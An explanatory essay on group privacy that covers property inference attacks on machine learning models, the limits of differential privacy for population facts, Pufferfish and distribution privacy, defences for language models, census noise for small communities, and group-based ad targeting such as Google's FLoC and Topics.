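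Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, also leak population facts. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, describes a broad set of tests in which property inference worked on every kind of diffusion model examined, including models of images and tables. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues attacked models that generate networks, such as maps of social ties or protein interactions. They measured the generated networks and assumed that the training data had the same properties. In one case, their estimate of the average number of links per member was off by only 0.005.

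An attacker can also detect whether a group's data was used in training at all. In multitask learning, several people or organisations train a shared component that turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and each of them adds a small final layer for their own task. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that try to determine whether the training included a particular task. They rely on the fact that the component tends to produce related lists for inputs from the same task. The attacker submits a few inputs, sometimes as few as four, and measures how closely the lists are related, without training any shadow models.

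What the attacker learns depends on the task. If a task consists of one person's photographs, the attacker learns that this person took part, which is an ordinary disclosure about an individual. If it consists of texts about one topic, such as Python programming, the attacker learns that the training data included this kind of text, which is closer to property inference.

The attacks worked even with inputs that were not in the training data, though less well than with the training records themselves. In a simplified mathematical model, Abascal and colleagues divide the attacker's evidence into a part that comes from having the training records and a part that comes from knowing what data from that task looks like. The first part shrinks as each task contributes more records, but the second does not. In principle, an attacker could therefore use data from people who contributed nothing to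 the training set to detect their community's data in it, because they resemble the members who did contribute.

Facts about a population can also make attacks on individuals more effective. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, used property inference to learn the mix of attributes in a training set, then used it to prepare an attribute inference attack. In one test, this raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 89%. The images in that test showed animals and vehicles, so the result is weak evidence of a danger to people.

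### Why differential privacy gives little protection

Training a model with differential privacy does little to hide a fact about a population, for the same reason that noise did not hide the town's rate of illness. Raising the share of women in one of Huang and colleagues' training sets from 50% to 51% would mean replacing 65 of the 6,500 conversations. Even if each replacement counts as only one change, group differential privacy at an epsilon of 1 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e^65, a 29-digit number, which puts no practical limit on what an attacker can learn.

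Salem and colleagues prove that a training method can prevent an attacker from telling apart two data sets that differ in one record and still offer no protection against property inference.

Consistent with the theory, Suri and colleagues found in experiments that defences based on noise, including differentially private training, did little to stop their attacks. Removing the sensitive attribute from the data is not a reliable solution either, because other details are correlated with it, as visits to a gynaecologist are with a patient's sex.

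It is also hard to say which facts count as leaks, as Suri and Evans acknowledge, because machine learning is supposed to capture facts about populations. Huang and colleagues answer that owners usually want to hide only a few facts, and that these often have little to do with the model's purpose. A customer service chatbot, for example, does not need to reflect how much its owner's customers earn.

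### The owner's secret and the group's interest

Most of this research aims to protect whoever owns the data. Huang and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot reveals that most of its customers have low incomes, and Wang and colleagues worry about the intellectual property of biomedical firms. Leaks like these might help a competitor without hurting any customer or patient. But Huang and colleagues also mention a hospital that treats many people with HIV and wants to keep this private to avoid stigma, and its patients probably want the same.

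An owner's wish for confidentiality can also conflict with a group's interest. Suppose a company sells skin cancer detection software that it trained almost entirely on photographs of white patients. The company may prefer to hide this, but Black patients would benefit from knowing it, because the software may miss their cancers. Property inference could expose the imbalance without the company's help. Salem and colleagues suggest using it to check training data for under-representation. Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that shifts a model's outputs towards a chosen ratio, but warn that such a defence could conceal demographic bias.

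*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk because it reveals a general fact about a data set, not about a particular person, and that the leak may at most embarrass the model's producer. It makes an exception for data from only one or a few people, such as health measurements on someone's phone. This conclusion is reasonable if privacy protects only individuals, but it does not show that property inference is harmless to groups, since the insurer that raised a whole town's premiums also relied on a general fact.

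A stronger reason for doubt is that the attack reveals the make-up of a training set, which may not match any community's. Huang and colleagues chose the 30% share of women in some of their training sets. Even the full ChatDoctor collection represents only the people whose conversations are in it. An attacker could learn about a town this way only if the training data represented the town, as records from its only hospital might.

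*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of harm to patients. A hospital trains a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an insurer can query it. The insurer uses differences in the model's accuracy across ages and races to work out whether the training data came from intensive care or from the emergency department, whose patients are younger and more diverse. The paper suggests that the insurer could use this to discriminate. But the insurer would learn little from this about the cost of covering people nearby, and may already have better information from its own claims. The danger would be greater if the attacker had no other source. For example, an armed group might use a model trained on an aid agency's interviews to learn the ethnic make-up of a refugee camp.

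None of these studies documents an attack on a deployed system that harmed a community. The researchers generally attacked models they had trained themselves, so they could check their estimates against the true figures. A real attacker usually could not check, and might act on a badly wrong estimate. For example, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-1 only on answers, sampled its outputs, and estimated that about two-thirds of the patients were women, when the true share was 30%.

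## Mathematical guarantees for groups instead of individuals

A data owner who wants to hide a fact about a population could add much more noise. To protect k people together under group differential privacy, the owner divides the epsilon it wants for the group by k.

Protecting larger groups this way quickly makes the published figures less accurate. Suppose the health department in the town of 10,000 wants to protect any group of 1,000 residents at a total epsilon of 1. It has to use an epsilon of 0.001 for each resident, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1,414 people. Since only 1,200 residents are ill, the published number of patients would be negative about 15% of the time. Chen and Ohrimenko note that group differential privacy is generally useful only for groups that are small compared with the whole data set. It would suit a household of ten, because an epsilon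 of 0.1 per person gives the household a total epsilon of 1, and the noise barely changes the town's rate.

The publisher also has to know how large a group to protect. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, prove that no fixed group size is enough, in general, to limit what a release can reveal about a population secret. In one of their proofs, only two data sets are possible, and they differ in more than k records. A guarantee for groups of k covers only pairs of data sets that differ in at most k records, so a program that announced which data set was real would satisfy it.

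That case is artificial, but an ordinary count has the same problem. Suppose the department protects any group of 50 residents at an epsilon of 1, and an insurer wants to know whether 12% or 10% of the town's 10,000 residents are ill. The true count is either 1,200 or 1,000, and an insurer who picks whichever is closer to the noisy published figure will be right 93% of the time. In a city of 100,000 with the same two possible rates, the counts would be 2,000 apart, and the insurer would almost never be wrong with the same amount of noise.

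The department could instead protect groups of 200, the number of residents whose health would have to change to turn one rate into the other. But this would add the same noise to every count, even counts that have little to do with illness.

### Naming the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, went on to develop a framework called Pufferfish privacy, in which the publisher has to state its assumptions. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, describe its three parts, which the town's health department might fill in like this:

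1. The secrets are the facts it may want to hide, such as "12% of residents are ill" and "10% of residents are ill".
2. The secret pairs are the secrets that outsiders should not be able to tell apart. The department might list 12% and 10% as a pair, but not 12% and 2%.
3. The plausible populations are probability models of how the data could have arisen, including how illness is related to things like age or car ownership. They also represent what an attacker might believe.

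Let X be the data set, which the framework treats as a random draw from a plausible population θ. A release method M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, every plausible population θ in which both are possible, and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S given s₁ and θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ S given s₂ and θ].

The limit applies in both directions. The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it compares two possible facts about the data instead of two data sets that differ in one record. An insurer who initially thought 12% and 10% were equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either at an epsilon of 1, and at most 52.5% sure at an epsilon of 0.1. Many versions add a small number, delta, to the right-hand side, which allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

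Zhang and colleagues use this framework to define two forms of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the records the owner holds. A hospital might want this if the national rate of a disease is well known but the rate among its patients is not. Distributional attribute privacy hides a fact about the population the records came from, such as the kind of customer a company aims to attract. The two facts can differ a lot in a small data set. If 5 of 20 surveyed residents are ill but 12% of the town is, the first form hides the 25% and the second hides the 12%.

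Distribution privacy expresses the same idea more simply. The publisher lists pairs of whole populations, such as one where 12% are ill and one where 10% are, and the release must look nearly the same whichever of the two produced the data. Yusuke Kawamoto and Takao Murakami proposed the definition in 2019 to protect single records in location services, and Chen and Ohrimenko applied it to entire data sets. They prefer it to distributional attribute privacy because the publisher needs probability models only for the facts it wants to hide, not for every attribute in the data. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) shows that distribution privacy and Pufferfish privacy are equivalent, so a method designed for one can also be used for the other.

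### How much noise a secret needs

The definitions do not include a method for producing a private release. Shuang Song and colleagues introduced the first general method, the Wasserstein mechanism, in 2017. The publisher starts with the figure it wants to release and works out how likely each value of that figure would be under each population in a pair. It then finds a way to turn one set of probabilities into the other by moving probability between values, keeping the longest move as short as possible. The length of that longest move is called the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If W is the largest such distance for any listed pair, the publisher adds Laplace noise with a scale of W divided by epsilon to the figure.

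Suppose the town wants to publish how many residents own a car without revealing whether 12% or 10% of residents are ill. Half of the ill residents own cars, compared with 60% of the others. If 12% are ill, 600 of the 1,200 ill residents and 5,280 of the other 8,800 own cars, which makes 5,880. If 10% are ill, the total is 500 plus 5,400, or 5,900. If we treat these shares as exact, all the probability moves from 5,880 to 5,900, so W is 20. The table compares the noise required when W is 20 with the noise required for group differential privacy, both at an epsilon of 1.

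| Published figure | If 12% are ill | If 10% are ill | Noise scale to hide this secret | Noise scale to protect any 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners | 5,880 | 5,900 | 20 | 200 |
| Ill residents | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

Group differential privacy needs ten times as much noise for the car count because it allows for the worst case, in which all 200 residents whose health differs also differ in whether they own a car. With a noise scale of 20, the published share of car owners is within half a percentage point of the truth about 92% of the time, compared with about 22% of the time with a scale of 200.

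The advantage disappears if the statistic the department publishes is the number of ill residents. The two possible counts are 200 apart, so hiding which is true takes as much noise as protecting any 200 people. No method can avoid this, because the count that readers want is also the information the department needs to hide.

An epsilon of 1 also gives weaker protection than it may seem to. An insurer who sees the noisy car count and picks the closer total will guess the illness rate correctly 70% of the time. Reducing epsilon to 0.1 lowers this to 52% but raises the noise scale to 200.

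The secret would not be easier to hide in a larger town. Ordinary differential privacy reduces accuracy less in a larger population, but here the gap between the two totals grows with the population. In a city of 100,000, the gap would be 200 car owners, and the noise would have to be ten times as large as in the town.

### Using what attackers do not know

In reality, car ownership among the ill would not be exactly 50%. If each resident's ownership were partly a matter of chance, the total would vary with a standard deviation of about 49, more than twice the gap of 20. Even with no added noise, the insurer would then guess the illness rate correctly only about 58% of the time. Chen and Ohrimenko use this kind of uncertainty to reduce the noise a publisher has to add, and show that in some cases none is needed.

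They also deal with rare outcomes that would otherwise require far too much noise. In their example, a figure can be 1, 2, 3 or 100. In one population, the probabilities of these values are 60%, 20%, 0% and 20%, and in the other they are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. To turn the first into the second, a tenth of the probability has to move from 100 to 3, so W is 97. If the publisher ignores that tenth, nothing has to move by more than 1. The noise becomes 97 times smaller, but delta is 10%, which is much too high for most purposes. The approach is more useful when the ignored outcomes are extremely unlikely, such as a few billionaires appearing in a survey of average income.

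Zhang and colleagues warn that a publisher may have to compute an exponential number of these distances, and they propose faster methods for data with a suitable structure, such as attributes that follow bell curves. Chen and Ohrimenko extend one of these methods, which requires the probabilities under the two populations to have the same shape and differ only in position, so that the publisher only has to measure the distance between their averages. If the publisher is releasing several statistics and knows how they change together when the secret changes, it can concentrate the noise on that combination and leave other combinations more accurate.

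### A test on census records

Chen and Ohrimenko tested these faster methods on records from a 1994 US census database. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 people and released five statistics about each sample: average age, average years of education, average weekly working hours, the number of women and the number of people who had never married. The attacker wanted to know whether 45% or 55% of the sample earned more than $50,000.

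After practising on 200 other samples whose incomes were known, the attacker guessed correctly 75% of the time when the statistics had no protection. With distribution privacy at an epsilon of 0.1, the success rate fell to near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

Chen and Ohrimenko measured the combined error in the five statistics by squaring the individual errors, adding them up and taking the square root. At an epsilon of 1, the combined error was about 35 for the basic distribution privacy method, 13 for its best version and 1,540 for group differential privacy. An error of 35 is still large for statistics like the number of women in a sample of 100.

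The protection that defeated the attack did much more damage to the statistics. At an epsilon of 0.2, the combined error was already 177 for the basic method and 70 for the best one, and it roughly doubles each time epsilon is halved. At 0.1, where the attack failed, the statistics would have been nearly useless. Income is strongly related to age, education and sex, so hiding it in these five statistics meant hiding much of the information they contained. The method would work better on statistics less closely related to the information being hidden.

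Distribution privacy also does not by itself protect individuals. In the car example, the publisher might be able to release the exact total, and someone who knew whether every other resident owned a car could then work out whether the last one did. A publisher that wants to protect both groups and individuals has to meet both definitions.

### Defending trained models

A trained model contains millions or billions of numbers, so it is usually impractical to compare all the versions that training could produce from two different populations. Zhang and Vorobeychik instead compare them along one direction at a time, where a direction is a weighted sum of those numbers. During training, they limit how much each example can change the model, estimate how many examples in each small batch could differ between the two populations, and add noise to match. In one experiment, they trained an image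 classifier in which the secret was the share of pictures labelled as cats. The method makes formal protection feasible for larger models, but a guarantee about single directions is weaker than one that covers everything an attacker could learn from the whole model.

An owner who still has the training data can use a much simpler defence by changing the fact before training. Suppose 30% of 6,500 medical conversations involve women. The owner can drop 2,600 conversations with men, leaving 1,950 of each, and an attacker who correctly estimates the share of women will learn only that it is 50%. This removes 40% of the data.

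The defence that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2026 works on language models that have already been trained. It uses alignment, the additional training that developers normally use to make a chatbot helpful and safe, to change how often the model writes about patients of each sex. The model's owner chooses a target, such as 50% women, and has the model generate many conversations. If too few involve women, the owner trains the model to prefer the ones that do, and if too many do, to prefer the ones that don't. Huang and colleagues tried two common techniques for this training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) repeatedly generates new outputs and rewards those that move the share of women towards the target.

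They tested the defence on versions of Llama-1 trained on whole conversations in which about 30%, 50% or 70% of patients were women. They used the sampling and word-frequency attacks from their earlier study. The table gives the attacks' average errors in percentage points. A larger error means better protection, up to the error from always guessing 50% without using the model.

| Defence | Sampling outputs | Word frequency | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
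|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Rebalancing the training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Making outputs more random | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| Alignment with DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| Alignment with GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |
| Always guessing 50% | 13.0 | 13.0 | |

Alignment made the sampling attack useless without reducing the quality of the answers. It only weakened the word-frequency attack, which still did clearly better than guessing, probably because alignment changes how many patients of each sex the model writes about but not all the wording patterns it learned in training. With unfamiliar prompts, for example, the word "her" remained almost as closely linked to the true share of women as before.

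Rebalancing the data worked against both attacks at least as well as would be expected if their estimates were always 50%, and it did not reduce quality on this task. On a second task, medical calculations, rebalancing lowered accuracy from 37.4% to 34.9%, while both kinds of alignment kept it at about 37%. Alignment is therefore most useful to an owner who no longer has the data or cannot afford to retrain the model.

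An owner who picks a target close to the true figure may also help the attacker. In another test, Huang and colleagues tried to hide the shares of conversations about digestive disorders (12.7%) and mental disorders (5.1%), with a target of 5% for each. With DPO, the sampling attack's error on digestive disorders rose from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. But its error on mental disorders fell from 2.9 points to 0.6, because the defence had moved the model's output to almost exactly the true figure.

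No theorem supports this defence. Huang and colleagues tested it only against the two attacks then known to work on language models, and the defence trained the model on prompts used in one of them. When they tried sampling with prompts left out of that training, the attack's error was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defence. A new kind of attack might have a smaller error. A formal guarantee would cover attacks not yet invented, but only if its assumptions about the population were right.

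### Choosing the secrets and the populations

Unlike differential privacy, Pufferfish and distribution privacy depend on assumptions about what the attacker knows and how the data arose. Chen and Ohrimenko assume that a domain expert can describe the plausible populations, but admit this may be difficult in practice. For their experiment, they estimated their models of the populations from about 25,000 other records in the same database.

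They prove that small mistakes do limited damage. If the assumed probabilities of the published figure are never wrong by more than a factor of e to the power λ, epsilon rises by at most 2λ. Larger mistakes can ruin the guarantee. Suppose the illness in the town turns out to prevent people from driving, so none of the ill residents own cars, while 60% of the others still do. The two possible totals are then 5,280 and 5,400, 120 apart instead of 20. With noise scaled to 20, an insurer who knew about the driving problem could tell a 12% rate from a 10% rate more than 97% of the time.

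The department could protect itself by listing many more populations, including ones where the illness strongly affects car ownership. But Pierquin and colleagues point out that another no-free-lunch theorem applies here, and allowing for too many possibilities makes the release inaccurate. Choosing the list of secret pairs involves the same compromise between protection and accuracy. The noise that hides the difference between 12% and 10% is too weak to hide the difference between 12% and 2%, which an insurer could detect from the car count 96% of the time.

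Repeated releases are also harder to control. Pierquin and colleagues explain that the privacy losses from separate releases do not always add up under Pufferfish privacy as they do under differential privacy. Suppose a clinic publishes the total number of people with either of two illnesses, and nobody has both. If outsiders have very little idea how common the second illness is, the total reveals almost nothing about the first. The number of people with the second illness also reveals nothing about the first. But anyone who has both figures can subtract one from the other to find how many people have the first illness. With Zhang and Vorobeychik's training method, privacy losses do add up, provided that the models are trained independently and compared along the same directions.

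The most important choice is what to hide, and mathematics cannot settle it. The data's owner may not choose to hide the facts that could hurt a group, and even a well-meaning publisher may not foresee which facts will become dangerous, as happened with the Dutch population register.

Hiding a fact about a group also hides it from the group's members. If the town's illness rate is secret, residents cannot use it to demand a clinic or find out whether a local factory is making them ill. A doctor could receive the exact figure under a contract, but the protection would then depend on the contract and on who gets access, not on the noise. These guarantees are most useful when the public needs a statistic that has little to do with the secret, as with the town's car owners.

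### What noise costs small groups

Data about small groups can become less useful even when nobody is trying to hide facts about those groups. Fitzsimons (2026) explains in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* that differential privacy normally adds about the same amount of noise to every count in a table, so the smallest counts have the largest relative errors.

Native American communities faced this problem in the 2020 census. The Census Bureau published exact population totals for states but added noise to the totals for smaller areas, including reservations and Alaska Native villages. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, warned that errors in the bureau's trial tables could harm small and remote communities, which rely on census figures for planning and funding. The noise alone was as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the bureau's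 software also had to remove negative numbers and make the figures for small areas add up to those for larger ones. In early trials, these adjustments tended to raise the counts for small populations and lower those for large ones.

The bureau responded by treating the tribal areas in each state as a separate branch of its geographic system, which made their totals more accurate. The tables on individual tribes that it published in 2023 still gave less detail for smaller populations. A large tribe's figures were divided by age and sex, while a small tribe might have only a total or, in some places, no figure at all.

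A publisher could instead add more noise to the counts of larger groups, which can tolerate larger errors, to give their members more privacy. David Pujol and Damien Desfontaines asked in 2023 whether this was possible. Fitzsimons answers with a method that adds noise to the logarithm of the count. Adding one person to a group of n changes the logarithm by about 1/n, so the same amount of noise hides a member of a large group much better than a member of a small one.

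If the average error is limited to 10% of the count, Fitzsimons's formulas give members of a group of 10,000 an epsilon of about 0.008, with a delta of one in a million. For a group of 100, epsilon is about 0.85, and for a group of 10 it is about 9, which is very weak protection. Fitzsimons proves that no method with the same limit on relative error can improve protection faster as groups grow. Small groups therefore get either less accurate figures or less privacy. Despite the paper's title, the guarantee still covers individuals, and anyone can learn the group's size to within about 10%.

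Statisticians who work with business data have considered the opposite arrangement, in which larger workplaces get weaker guarantees. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that giving some businesses strictly weaker protection than others is hard to justify as public policy. The same objection applies to giving members of small communities weaker privacy.

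A workplace is a group whose size may be confidential even when its existence is not. Webb and colleagues point out that hiding only one employee's presence would reveal a company's headcount too precisely, while hiding all of Disneyland Resort, with about 36,000 employees, would make statistics for the region meaningless. They propose making it hard for outsiders to tell apart any two values within a range around each true figure. The range is a larger share of the true figure for small workplaces, but it is wider in absolute terms for large ones.

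They recommend basing the range on square roots. If a publisher treated two headcounts as close when their square roots differed by no more than 1, a workplace with 100 employees would have a range of 81 to 121, and Disneyland's would run from about 35,600 to 36,400. The same rule could hide the exact population of a village of 100, but an error of 20 people matters much more to a village planning a school than an error of 400 does to anyone studying employment at Disneyland.

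## Profiling and persuading audiences without identifying anyone

A company advertising to Disneyland's employees could also tolerate an error of 400 people. It needs to know roughly what those employees want or worry about, but not who they are. Influencing an audience means choosing a message for a group based on knowledge about the group.

Such influence is often harmless, and sometimes welcome. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) describes how Subaru courted gay and lesbian drivers in the 1990s by putting coded references on the licence plates of the cars in its advertisements. The same technique becomes manipulation when it exploits a group's fears or weaknesses. Advertising companies have sold access to audiences with labels such as "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests" and "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant". A lender could offer ruinous loans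 to the second audience without knowing anyone's name.

### What an advertising test reveals

Advertisers learn about audiences mainly through A/B tests, in which they run two versions of an advertisement and compare the results. Hogan and colleagues imagine a company that sells meal kits to busy people and wants to know whether to focus on parents. It makes one advertisement with a toddler and one without. An advertising network shows them to people in the chosen audience, records who later buys a kit, credits each purchase to an advertisement the buyer saw, and sends the company the totals.

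Suppose 10,000 people see each version, and 200 buy after seeing the toddler and 150 after seeing the other version. The company knows from earlier tests that the toddler raises the share of parents who buy by one percentage point and makes no difference to anyone else. Here it raised the share of all viewers who buy by half a point, so about half the audience are probably parents. This estimate has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, which would fall to about 2 points with a million viewers per version.

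Differential privacy would hardly affect the estimate. If the network released the two totals at an epsilon of 1, the added noise in each would have a standard deviation of 1.4 purchases, while the totals already vary by 12 to 14 purchases by chance. The standard error would rise from 18.5 points to 18.6.

The company can also be wrong. If the toddler picture is simply better, it will sell more kits to everybody, and the company will overestimate the number of parents. But once it believes that its audience contains many new parents, it can run further tests, such as whether they prefer healthy meals. Researchers have used the same tools to study people in general, for instance to find out whether conservatives are more attached to brands.

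### Why a useful system has to leak

Apple, Google, Meta and Mozilla have proposed ways of reporting purchases that keep an advertiser from linking them to a person, in most cases by adding noise. Hogan and colleagues object that engineers have designed private ad selection and private reporting of results separately, and that the two together can reveal information that neither would reveal alone.

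Their model therefore covers the whole process. It draws users from a population, each with a list of traits. One function determines which website a user visits, another selects the advertisement, a third determines whether the user buys, a fourth credits the purchase to an advertisement, and a fifth produces the report. The advertiser sees only the report. The model leaves out all accidental leaks, so a real system would reveal at least as much.

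Hogan and colleagues call such a system useful if it meets four modest conditions:

- People are more likely to be shown advertisements that suit them.
- They are more likely to respond to advertisements that suit them.
- The system usually credits a purchase to the advertisement that caused it.
- A statistical test on the noisy report usually gives the same answer as a test on the exact figures.

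They prove that any system meeting these conditions fails to provide attribute privacy (the guarantee that hides a chosen fact about a data set or population) for at least one trait of the audience. This is true even if the system's reports satisfy differential privacy with an epsilon below 1.

The proof uses a guessing game much like the one for property inference. An advertiser tries to tell which of two populations its audience came from, such as one with many parents and one with few. Suppose that without any privacy protection it can do so five times in six after reaching n people. Hogan and colleagues show that in the private system it can still be right at least 77% of the time if it reaches n′ people, where

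n′ < (100 × n / ε) × (α / α′).

Here α measures how strongly the ordinary system favours advertisements that suit the viewer, and α′ measures the same for the private system. If an ordinary campaign needs 1,000 viewers, a private one with equally strong targeting and an epsilon of 0.5 needs fewer than 200,000. If its targeting is half as strong, it needs fewer than 400,000.

Those figures are upper limits, and the true values are probably much lower. Nearly a factor of ten comes from the gap between the upper and lower estimates of sample size used in the proof, and would remain even if the targeting had not changed. In simulations, the private and ordinary systems needed increasingly similar numbers of viewers as campaigns grew, because the noise mattered less. This kind of privacy therefore hampers a small shop much more than a multinational that can buy millions of views.

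The theorem is limited in scope. It establishes only that some trait will leak, which may be something as minor as a liking for healthy meals. It also assumes that a useful system must let advertisers run statistical tests on their audiences, so the leak follows almost directly from what they pay for. The proof would not apply to a network that chose suitable advertisements without telling advertisers anything about which ones worked, but few advertisers would want to use such a network.

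The danger is greatest when the advertiser supplies the audience. Many platforms let a business upload its mailing list and advertise to the people on it. Hogan and colleagues compare this to learning that the members of a particular science fiction book club have an unusually high rate of cancer. The finding is about those members, not the effects of science fiction, and whoever holds the membership list knows their names. This is closer to the case of Bob's infected household than to the discovery that smoking is dangerous.

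Hogan and colleagues want reporting systems to take account of the audience, so that a campaign for therapy gets more protection than one for clothes. Most proposed systems receive no information about whom an advertisement was for, because engineers try to collect as little data as possible. Protecting a group would mean giving the system more information about how advertisers target that group. Someone would also have to decide which traits are sensitive, and that can depend on the advertisement. For example, people mind less when a dating service uses their relationship status than when a divorce lawyer does.

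### Google's cohorts

Google once tried to replace tracking individuals with targeting groups. Advertising companies had long tracked people across the web with third-party cookies, small files that a company stores in a visitor's browser through websites that carry its content. Browsers other than Google's Chrome had begun to block these files. Google, which also sells advertising, found in a 2019 experiment that disabling the cookies cut the average revenue of 500 large publishers by 52%.

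Google's first substitute for third-party cookies was Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC, which it tested on millions of Chrome users in 2021. Berke and Calacci (2022) explain how it worked in *Privacy Limitations Of Interest-based Advertising On The Web*. Each week the browser condensed the list of websites a person had visited in the past seven days into a short code, using a method that tends to give similar lists the same code. A central server sorted the codes into cohorts of at least 2,000 users. Websites and advertisers could ask the browser for its cohort number, but not for the list of sites.

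The result was 33,872 algorithmic cohorts. None had a name, and a user's cohort could change every week. An advertiser could still learn that members of cohort 12,345 often bought running shoes, and show shoe ads to everyone in it.

A minimum cohort size of 2,000 gives k-anonymity, but the members of a cohort can still all have the same sensitive trait. Google therefore added a check based on t-closeness. It listed sensitive kinds of website, such as medical, religious and political, and blocked any cohort whose members visited one kind much more often than Chrome users in general. With the limit set at a difference of 10 percentage points, Google blocked about 2.3% of cohorts, or nearly 800. Browsers in a blocked cohort returned no cohort number.

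This limit is lenient for uncommon interests. If 1% of all users visited one kind of sensitive site, a cohort in which 10% did so would pass, even though its members were ten times as likely as users overall to visit such sites. A stricter limit would have blocked this cohort, but also many others that advertisers could have used.

Google promised that Chrome would not put people in groups it deemed sensitive, but critics doubted that any company could define which groups were sensitive. In *Early design review for the FLoC API*, reviewers for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, warned that merely being linked to a marginalised group can expose a person to harm, and that sensitive categories differ between places and change over time. Digiday, a trade publication, reported a related worry that an attacker could target a cohort "even though they don't have access to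 any specific user".

After the trial ended, Berke and Calacci tested one version of this fear, that the cohorts would reveal people's race. They rebuilt the cohorts from a year of browsing on more than 90,000 American devices. Race was related to which websites people visited, but not noticeably to which cohort they were in. They caution that a different way of forming groups might have changed the result. Their data recorded race only by household and in four broad categories, and they did not test for religion, illness or sexuality.

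The system did worse at its original purpose, protecting individuals. Although thousands of people might share a cohort number, a company that saw the same browser each week could record its sequence of numbers, which very few people would share. In Berke and Calacci's data, more than half of devices had a unique sequence after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four.

### The end of Topics

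Google replaced FLoC with a system called Topics at the start of 2022. Chrome sorted the websites a person visited into interests with ordinary names, such as "Fitness" or "Travel", and each week it picked one of the person's five most frequent interests to show to advertisers. The names made the groups much easier for outsiders to inspect, and users could see and delete their own topics. Google had also removed subjects it considered sensitive from the list.

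Chrome also replaced the real topic with a random one 5% of the time so that people could deny an interest, but this made denials only slightly more plausible. With 469 topics on the list, a particular topic would come up by chance only about once in 9,400 times. If that topic was the real one for 1% of users, it would be real for about 99% of the users whose browsers showed it.

Topics failed commercially. Google had meant it to take over when Chrome stopped accepting third-party cookies, but it repeatedly postponed blocking the cookies and dropped the plan in 2024. Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026), in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, found that use of most of Google's Privacy Sandbox tools had stopped growing by the third quarter of 2024. In October 2025, Google announced in its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that it would retire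 Topics and most of the other tools, citing "their low levels of adoption".

For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites every week as the programme wound down. In January 2026, about 17% of sites still used Topics once a visitor had accepted tracking, while about three-quarters still used third-party cookies. Advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems around groups when they could keep tracking individuals.

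Chrome's engineers recorded the last stages in a public thread, Xiao (2025), *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. The share of page loads that used Topics fell from 13% in November 2025 to 4.9% in June 2026. The engineers then planned to make Chrome refuse requests for topics and to delete the working code in version 152, leaving a dummy in its place so that old websites would not break. Google's release notes for the August and September versions, *Chrome 152* (2026) and *Chrome 153* (2026), list the removal of related advertising tools but do not mention Topics.

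### Who ends up seeing an advertisement

An advertiser that wants to reach everyone may still reach mostly men, because the platform decides which members of the chosen audience see the advertisement, largely by predicting who will respond.

For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought sets of Facebook advertisements with the same target audience and budget, so that any difference in who saw them came from the platform. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75% Black. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build target audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different regions, then inferred race from where the advertisements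 appeared.

They also made some pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still detect what they showed. Facebook delivered these in a skewed way too, which suggests that its software had predicted from the picture who would be interested before any users reacted.

This group harm can occur without a hostile advertiser. A woman who never saw the lumber job ad would still have missed it if Facebook had deleted her past clicks but kept its general prediction about women. She is also unlikely to find out that she missed it.

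In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. For each advertisement, Meta calculates a group's share of the views that the advertisement could have had, and its share of the views it actually had. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

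variance = ½ × Σ |share of possible views − share of actual views|.

If men and women each account for half of the possible views but men get 40% of the actual ones, the variance is 10%. When the variance is too high, Meta's system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular viewers. Under the settlement, variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and variance by estimated race had to be 10% or less for 81% of them. Meta has also applied the system to job and credit advertisements.

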